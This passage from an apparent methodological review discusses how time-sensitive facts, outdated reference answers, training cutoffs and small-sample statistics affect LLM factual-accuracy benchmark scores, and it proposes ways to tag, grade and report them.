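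Errors in the other direction are also likely, because a search that finds an old page can return the same outdated answer as the benchmark. Although the search was meant to find the current answer, the instructions to Qwen2.5-14B made this error more likely. The model was supposed to treat evidence as sufficient even if it was "not the most recent", and to reject outdated information only if it was more than a decade old and not identified as such.

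The step that selected time-sensitive questions seems to have worked better. On 150 questions that people had also labeled, Qwen2.5-14B found every time-sensitive one, but about one in six of the questions it flagged was stable. These false alarms lower the drift score because they add questions whose answers haven't changed.

The researchers also use one statistic to support two claims. In the main text, they cite the limited agreement between references and retrieved answers (mostly a kappa below 0.6) as evidence that the references are out of date. In an appendix, they cite the agreement between the same answers (reported as 0.5 to 0.8) as evidence that the search is reliable. Agreement alone can't establish either claim, because a disagreement may come from an outdated reference or a bad search.

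GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B may also have biased the results, because they helped produce the "current" answers and were also among the models tested. GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate on four of the benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-14B had the highest on the fifth. Their training data may have included more recent facts, but a model's answers are also likely to match ones it helped produce.

#### References that were never right

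The drift score counts every disagreement between a reference and a retrieved answer, even if the reference was never correct. One of Jiang and colleagues' own examples may be such a case. One BoolQ question is whether people have to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British broadcaster's streaming service, and the reference answer is yes. In their reply to a reviewer, Jiang and colleagues say that viewers can now watch for free with adverts. But the accompanying passage describes a paid subscription that removed the adverts, so the basic service was probably already free and the reference answer wrong from the start.

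To distinguish outdated reference answers from ones that were always wrong, the researchers would have to check what the right answer was when each benchmark came out. If a reference answer was right then but is wrong now, it is out of date.

#### Two scores that don't add up

Two of the drift scores conflict with other numbers in the paper. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with old references and its accuracy with current answers add up to 151%. If 63.78% of the references were outdated, as the drift score implies, the sum could be at most 136%, because a reply can't match both an outdated reference and the current answer. Questions with outdated references would contribute at most 64%, and the rest at most twice 36%.

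BoolQ's answers are yes or no, so a reply to a question with an outdated reference should match one of the two answers. The share of such questions, calculated from each model's scores, is between 26% and 30% for all eight models. This range is probably closer to BoolQ's true drift score, and using it would reduce the outdated share of the whole benchmark from 8.8% to about 4%.

The figure of 24.19% for time-sensitive questions with outdated reference answers in Natural Questions looks too low. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 24.06% of the time-sensitive questions. If the 24.19% figure were right, the model must have given the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated reference, yet it got only 17% of the other time-sensitive questions right.

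Both doubtful drift scores equal Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy with current answers on the same benchmark, to two decimal places. This could be a copying error, or the model comparing the answers may have been inconsistent, for instance by matching one reply to two answers it had classified as different. The scores for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA are consistent with the rest of the paper, and SelfAware's is off by only about one point.

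These problems make the exact drift scores hard to rely on, but they don't undermine the basic finding, since the population question in SelfAware has an outdated reference answer. The misleading rates and gaps for these small models from 2023 and 2024 also may not apply to current systems, which should know more of the updated answers.

### Leave changing answers out

One way to keep reference answers from going out of date is to include only questions whose answers don't change. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach for SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Question writers had to make each question specific enough to have one permanent answer. For example, they couldn't ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, but they could ask who her partner is in season 13.

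Each question also had to be answerable by 31 December 2023. "Who is the UK prime minister?" would fail the test, but "Who became UK prime minister in October 2022?" would pass. Writers weren't allowed to just add "as of 2023" to a question, because the researchers thought this would make the set contrived.

ChatGPT checked the questions for answers that might change. A second person then answered each question independently and judged whether its answer would stay the same, and the researchers dropped any question that failed. A third person answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and the researchers used the results to estimate that about 3% of the set had an error, most often an ambiguous question, conflicting sources or more than one right answer. They did this check when the set was new, so it couldn't detect answers that changed later.

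Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian towns, and compared the references with sources found by models that could search. They had no separate step for finding outdated answers, although comparing sources could have caught some.

They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range, which allows for imprecise answers but doesn't stop a reference from going out of date. In an example from their instructions to the grading model, the reference is a famous paper's citation count of 120,000, and anything between 118,000 and 122,000 counts as correct. That count keeps rising. If the paper gained 20,000 citations a year, the true count would pass the top of the range in about five weeks.

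Stable questions can also have wrong reference answers. Haas and colleagues print an example that asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and gives the answer as 33.7738. That is close to the city's longitude, and its latitude is about 14 degrees south. A model that answers correctly would be marked wrong, even though the city's latitude hasn't changed.

Leaving out questions whose answers change makes scores from different years easier to compare, but it removes the questions on which outdated knowledge matters. A model that had learned nothing since the end of 2023 could in principle score 100% on SimpleQA and still name the wrong prime minister. The test also can't measure whether a model recognizes that an answer may have changed. It isn't much use for comparing chatbots that search either, because models with search tools got nearly perfect scores on Haas and colleagues'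 version.

### Refresh the references

FreshQA keeps questions whose answers change and updates the reference answers. Vu and colleagues gave each question an expected next review date, and they ask researchers to use the latest version as soon as possible after its release.

This remedy works only while somebody keeps making the updates. Vu and colleagues promise them "weekly or upon request" on the project's page. A copy of the page held by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the versions up to May 2025. Most are a week or two apart, but none appeared between 18 December 2024 and 3 February 2025. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January, so for two weeks even the latest version would have had an outdated reference answer to a question about who was US president. Yang and colleagues used a version from April 2026, so updates were still appearing then.

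Automatic searches could help keep a benchmark current. Jiang and colleagues told a reviewer that finding current answers to the 798 time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions cost $49.53, or about six cents each, almost all of it in search fees. But roughly one retrieved answer in ten was wrong, so replacing references automatically would be unwise. Having a person check only the retrieved answers that differ from the reference would be cheaper than checking everything by hand, though it would miss cases where the search returned the same outdated answer as the benchmark.

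It also helps to know how often each question needs checking. *How often do Answers Change?* criticizes refreshed benchmarks for not considering how often their answers change. That seems only partly fair to FreshQA, which groups questions into three classes by how quickly their answers change and gives each question a review date. Still, finer classes would make the reviews easier to plan.

Updating a benchmark's reference answers makes it harder to measure progress. If an old model scores 60% on one version and a new model scores 65% on a version from a year later, the new model may be better, or the new answers may be easier. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by running both models on the same version. Even then, the new model may have an advantage because its training text is more recent.

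### Attach an as-of date

A reference answer with an as-of date stays correct permanently. But if evaluators record the date only beside the reference and not in the question, the model still answers for the day it is asked. Evaluators can then see that the reference may be old, but a current answer can still be marked wrong.

To prevent that, evaluators have to put the date in the prompt. Hu and colleagues tell models to answer "as of" a stated year and to treat words such as "current", "now" and "latest" as referring to that year. The models also get a set of documents, most of them dated, that give conflicting values, and have to find the latest value that still held in that year. If a new person took over a post during the year, the prompt would need an exact day.

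Once the date is in the prompt, the test no longer measures what a model tells people who ask without giving a date, as most people do. A model might name Burnham when the prompt says "as of 1 December 2026" and Starmer when it doesn't, as many models did with Vietnam's old and new provinces. The question also becomes a test of history as time passes. By 2030, a model could answer it correctly and still give the wrong name for the current prime minister.

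### Keep the old answers as well

An evaluator who updates a reference answer by overwriting the old one can no longer tell whether a model's wrong answer is outdated or was never correct. Phan and Nguyen avoided this in their test on Vietnam by storing both the old and new province for each address. They also included places that the provincial reform didn't affect. If a model does badly on those too, its errors can't all be due to the reform.

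If a benchmark stores the dates when each answer was correct, researchers who saved a model's replies in June 2026 can grade them later against the answer that was correct in June.

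## How should accuracy scores be read once questions are tagged by time?

Even when every reference answer is current, a total score depends on the share of questions about changing facts. Temporal tags let evaluators measure that share and score each group of questions separately.

### The mix of questions can reverse a ranking

Suppose evaluators test two models on stable and changing facts, and then calculate their totals for two different mixes of questions.

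| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable facts | 92% | 88% |
| Changing facts | 50% | 60% |
| Total if 90% of questions are stable | 87.8% | 85.2% |
| Total if half are stable | 71% | 74% |

Model A leads on the first mix and Model B on the second, although neither model has changed. If *s* is the share of stable questions,

total = *s* × (score on stable facts) + (1 − *s*) × (score on changing facts).

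A is 4 points better on stable facts and B is 10 points better on changing ones. If *s* is the share of questions about stable facts, they tie overall when 4*s* = 10(1 − *s*), which gives an *s* of about 71%.

Both rankings are valid. Someone who uses a model for history homework asks mostly stable questions and should choose A. In a newsroom, perhaps 80% of questions are about changing facts, and B would lead by 65.6% to 58.4%. A reader can't work out either result from the published total alone.

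Such reversals happen between groups of real questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares 15 models on questions sorted by subject. In 29.5% of the pairs of models, the one that did better on science did worse on art and sports. The paper didn't sort questions by time, but the same arithmetic applies to any tag.

The mix of question dates also matters when a test pools questions from many years. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 models on 12 datasets with dated items, including news questions, patents and medical abstracts. When they predicted each model's score on the next year's items, using only the latest year's score gave an average error about a third lower than averaging the scores from all earlier years. Many of these tasks test skills more than facts, so outdated knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

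### Small groups give uncertain scores

If 90% of a 400-question test is stable, only 40 questions are about changing facts. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Model B's 60% on 40 questions has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so its true score could plausibly be from 45% to 75%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 370 questions on changing facts.

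Because both models answered the same questions, the best way to compare them is to count the questions that only one of them got right. Suppose B alone was right on six of the 40 and A alone on two, which gives B its 10-point lead. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. B's lead on changing facts, and the ranking reversal that depends on it, could easily be due to chance.

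Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula typically makes the interval much too narrow for groups of fewer than a few hundred questions. It can also give impossible values, such as an interval of 88% to 102% for a model that got 38 of 40 questions right. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small groups, gives 83% to 99%.

Questions about the same event also aren't independent. If a model always gets all four questions about an election right or all four wrong, 40 such questions carry as much information as ten, and the margin of error doubles to about 30 points. Asking the same questions every day, as Full Fact did, doesn't solve this, because it adds no new questions. Methods for handling such clusters exist, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that most question-and-answer tests didn't report error bars.

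Tags also multiply the number of comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, so comparing each pair on four tags gives 180 comparisons. Even if all the models were equally good, about nine would look significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for such calculations, re-analyzes one public comparison of models. After correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant.

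*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test made of human-written puzzles, shows how small the recent groups can be. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 52.6% of 749 puzzles posted by 2020, 43.1% of 130 from 2021 to 2024 and 47.2% of 36 from 2025. The last score has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the apparent recovery in 2025 means little. In a separate comparison of nine models, the newest group had 56 puzzles, and only the three largest drops in accuracy were more than twice their standard error. This group was meant to contain puzzles posted after the models' cutoffs, but the puzzles were not post-cutoff for three of the nine models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7), which have stated cutoffs in June 2026.

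### Different cutoffs turn the same questions into different tests

Whether a fact changed before or after the cutoff depends on the model as well as the fact. The table gives the time between each of three changes and each of two cutoffs.

| Date of the change | Model with a September 2025 cutoff | Model with a March 2026 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 3 months before | 9 months before |
| January 2026 | 4 months after | 2 months before |
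| July 2026 | 10 months after | 4 months after |

Only the second model could have learned about the January change in training. To score by distance from the cutoff, evaluators group questions by how long before or after the model's cutoff each answer last changed. They can then compare the two models on, for example, changes in the six months before each model's cutoff.

The right way to compare two models depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a closed-book model today should compare them on the same current questions, because more recent knowledge is a real advantage. A researcher who wants to know which model learns recent facts more thoroughly, or more often abstains when it lacks the answer, should compare them on questions equally far from each model's training cutoff. This requires questions from different months for each model, and one month's questions may be harder than another's.

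Grouping questions by calendar period can mix those from before and after a model's cutoff. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable world events, accuracy was fairly steady for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for events from 2023 to 2025. The models' stated cutoffs ranged from 2023 to August 2024, so the last group contained a different share of unseen events for each model. Most models also declined to answer questions about that period more often, so some of the drop came from abstentions.

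#### Measuring where knowledge runs out

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' financial knowledge extends in time. They built 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, half about China and half about the United States, and gave them to ten models without search. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. For each model, they fitted monthly accuracy with a line that starts level, falls and then levels off, and recorded the first month on the lower level. They repeated this on 1,000 random samples to see how much that month varied.

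| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the lower level | Middle 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

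The measured months are mostly close to the stated cutoffs, but the decline can start much earlier. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall on questions about October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. An evaluator could correctly tag an April 2026 question as "before the cutoff" even though the model's accuracy had already declined for that month. The measured month also varied by subject. For Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for economics and policy.

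To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers also gave them to four older models, whose scores fell less. This is a weak check because the older models generally scored close to 25%, so their scores could hardly fall further. A better control would be a model that had learned about both periods.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a natural experiment of this kind in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 yes/no forecasting questions whose outcomes became known in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek's, and told both models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a model gives and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions settled after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21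 to DeepSeek's 0.23.

Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the scores on the late-2024 questions, and DeepSeek probably benefited from having learned some of the outcomes. But this comparison covers only two models, and forecasting differs from recalling a fact.

For their main test, the researchers kept only questions settled either before all the models' cutoffs or after all of them. This is the simplest fair design, but it leaves fewer usable questions as evaluators add newer models.

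#### Which cutoff to use

All these methods depend on knowing the cutoff. *LLMLagBench* lists up to three kinds of cutoff date for each model. For Cohere's Command R+, the cutoff is July 2024 according to the developer and January 2023 according to the model's own output, while the test detected partial cutoffs in May 2022 and February 2023.

The opposite error is also possible. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, and suggests using the release date as a strict upper limit. Evaluators could therefore group questions by whether the change happened before the stated cutoff, between the cutoff and the release, or after the release. The last group is the only one for which they can be confident that the answer was not in the training text. Even then, they need to check that nobody has updated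 the model or put newer facts in its system prompt.

*FutureBench* (2026) relies less on dates. It first tested each model on every question without documents, to see which questions the model could already answer, and then tested how models use supplied documents. This is more reliable than assuming that a model knows everything from before its cutoff.

### Checking the dates as well as the answer

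A model can correctly answer a question about a changing fact even if its training text predates the latest change. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2020, and someone asks it in 2026 who the US president is. It answers "Donald Trump", which is correct only because he returned to office in 2025. If it adds that his current term began in January 2017, the wrong date shows that its information is outdated.

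*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TDBench, a test that checks such dates. Its questions come from databases in which every entry has start and end dates. A program writes a database query and runs it to get the correct answer and dates. GPT-4o then turns the query into an ordinary question. One example asks which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. A complete reply names Michel Temer and gives the end of his term as 1 January 2019.

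Time accuracy is the share of replies with correct dates. If a question requires both a start date and an end date, getting one right earns half credit. A stricter combined score counts a reply as correct only if the answer and all the required dates are correct.

The table compares answer accuracy with this combined score on questions about the current state of the world, in percent.

| Model | Wikipedia facts, answer only | Wikipedia facts, answer and dates | Law, answer only | Law, answer and dates |
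|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 48.8 | 84.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6 | 56.7 | 84.6 | 44.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3 | 32.8 | 84.3 | 29.8 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 49.6 | 26.1 | 90.1 | 28.6 |
| Average of all eight models | 56.9 | 35.2 | 83.5 | 40.7 |

Average accuracy falls by 22 points on Wikipedia facts and 43 points on law. About 38% of the correct Wikipedia answers and 51% of the correct law answers failed the date check.

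Checking dates also changes the rankings. On Wikipedia facts, GPT-4o scores best when only answers count, but Llama leads when dates count too. On law, Granite falls from first to last. The law questions are about same-sex marriage and may have only a few possible answers, so a model could often guess the answer correctly, but dates are much harder to guess.

A wrong date doesn't prove that the answer was a guess. In one of the researchers' examples, a model correctly names the king of Sweden but gives the wrong start date for his reign, a mistake many people could make. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the drop in accuracy may be smaller for current ones. A language model judged the dates, and it was about 91% accurate when people checked its work.

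### Does a stale answer deserve credit if it has a date?

"Keir Starmer, as of September 2025" was a true statement in December 2026, but it shouldn't count as a correct answer to a user who asked then who the prime minister was, because the user couldn't learn from it who held the office at that time. It is still better than "Keir Starmer" alone, because the user can see from the date that the answer may have changed.

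Evaluators could count stale answers that include a date separately from those that don't. Suppose Models C and D each answer 40 questions about changing facts, and each gives 20 correct answers, 14 stale answers and six confabulations. Model C attaches a correct date to 12 of its stale answers, while Model D attaches none.

| | Correct | Stale, correctly dated | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
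| Model D | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Full credit for dated answers would raise Model C's accuracy to 80%, as if it knew 32 current facts. Without a separate category for dated answers, both models would have an error rate of 50%, and Model C would get no credit for its warnings. Kalai and colleagues argued that giving no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. Grading that ignores dates could similarly give developers little reason to train models to include dates in their answers.

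The date has to be true for the answer to qualify, so "Rishi Sunak, as of September 2025" is wrong. "As of my last update" is less useful because the user may not know when that was. Evaluators should also check how often a model adds dates to stable facts, because the date in "Paris is the capital of France, as of September 2025" doesn't help users decide what to check.

A stale answer that states its date is less excusable from a chatbot that can search than from a closed-book model, because the chatbot could have looked up the new name.

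### How to grade a prompt about a current debate

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Do voter ID laws keep eligible people from voting?" No single answer is correct, but many statements in the reply may still be checkable.

| Statement in the reply | How to grade it |
|---|---|
| "This state has asked voters for photo ID since March 2026." | Compare it with the law on the as-of date |
| "A study of the last election found no effect on turnout." | Check what the study found |
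| "Most researchers think the effect is small." | Compare it with a recent review of the research |
| "The laws are a price worth paying for secure elections." | Check whether the reply presents it as one side's view |

The first three statements are factual claims, though the third may be hard to check if no good review exists. If the state's law really took effect in May and the other two claims are true, the reply gets two of the three right. The last statement is a judgement, so it doesn't belong in the accuracy score.

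A reply can contain only true claims and still be one-sided, for example by mentioning only the studies that found no effect. Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether the reply covers the main positions and says who holds them. They should list those positions before reading any replies, so that the models' answers don't influence the list. The list should include only positions that informed sources hold.

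Abstentions also need separate treatment. Declining to say whether photo ID laws are justified may be a suitable answer to a question of values, but declining to say whether a state asks for photo ID is an abstention on a question of fact.

Scoring claims individually lets a model raise its score by adding easy facts that nobody asked for. Evaluators can reveal this padding by reporting the average number of factual claims per reply and the share of replies with at least one false claim.

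Graders may also disagree about what is fact and what is judgement. For example, they may differ on whether a law "keeps" someone from voting if that person could have obtained an ID but didn't. Evaluators should define such terms in advance and report how often two graders agree.

Scores for factual accuracy and balance should stay separate. If evaluators combine them into one pass rate, a low score on current debates could mean either that a model gets facts wrong or that graders found its answers one-sided. Evaluators could not fairly compare that rate with accuracy on undisputed questions.

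### The case against relying on tags

Tagging questions by time takes judgement, even when the task seems easy. The students who checked the tags in *How often do Answers Change?* rated the task's difficulty at 2.3 on average, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), but their majority choice often differed from the dataset's tag. Tags also go out of date, so a group labeled "stable" may contain facts that have since changed.

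A gap in accuracy between two groups of questions may have little to do with time. *Test of Time* (2025) compares two kinds of question based on the same scientific papers. When models had to fill in missing text, their accuracy mostly fell for papers published after their cutoffs. When they answered multi-step questions that a language model had written from the papers, there was no such fall. An evaluator could therefore find or miss a gap depending on how the questions were written.

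Older material isn't always easier. Thomas and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did better on more recent questions in a set based on news from 2007 to 2020. That whole period is well before the models' cutoffs, so missing training text can't easily explain the trend. The same models did worse on more recent papers in a test of scientific citations.

The earnings test in *FinCutBench* suggests how much question difficulty can affect accuracy. The test asked models to recall companies' earnings per share for quarters before and after the models' knowledge ran out. *FinCutBench* also gave the same questions to an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and subtracted its change in accuracy from theirs.

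| Model | Before | After | Change | Change beyond the older model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 31% | −56 points | −47 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40% | 30% | −11 points | −1 point |

Most of Sol's drop goes beyond the older model's, as we would expect if Sol had learned the earlier results but not the later ones. Haiku's accuracy fell by 11 points, but the older model's fell by about 10 on the same questions, so the later earnings were probably harder to guess. Without that comparison, a reader could easily attribute Haiku's whole drop to its cutoff.

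Question difficulty can also reverse model rankings. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) gives an example of two models where one does better on easy questions and the other on hard ones. If a test's questions about changing facts are also harder, difficulty could explain why two models rank differently on stable and changing facts.

An untagged total depends on the same differences in difficulty and subject, so removing the tags wouldn't solve any of these problems. But a tag alone can't show why a model did worse.

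### What to report

Readers need to know how evaluators ran a test before they can interpret the scores. Here is an example for a closed-book test of Model B.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| As-of date of the reference answers | 1 December 2026 |
| Date of the run | 1 December 2026 |
| Model | Exact version, stated cutoff of September 2025, released in January 2026 |
| Search setting | Off, with no documents supplied |
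| Date cue | "1 December 2026" in the system prompt |
| Tag rule | "Changing" if the answer is likely to change within ten years |
| Tagging | Two annotators in November 2026, with a kappa of 0.7 |

The as-of date and the run date should match, so that graders don't mark current answers wrong. For a chatbot with search, the report should also name the search tool and note whether the chatbot used it for each question.

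The results should include the number of questions and all three rates for each group.

| Tag | Questions | Accuracy (95% interval) | Error rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 360 | 88% (84–91%) | 9% | 3% |
| Changing | 40 | 60% (45–74%) | 25% | 15% |

Evaluators should also divide errors into stale answers and confabulations where possible. They should report disputed questions in a separate row, basing accuracy on the factual claims and scoring balance separately.

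Readers can use these figures to calculate overall accuracy for their own mix of questions. Someone who expects half of their questions to be about changing facts would get 74% for Model B, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 40 questions about changing facts, so adding more of them would improve the estimate far more than adding questions about stable facts.
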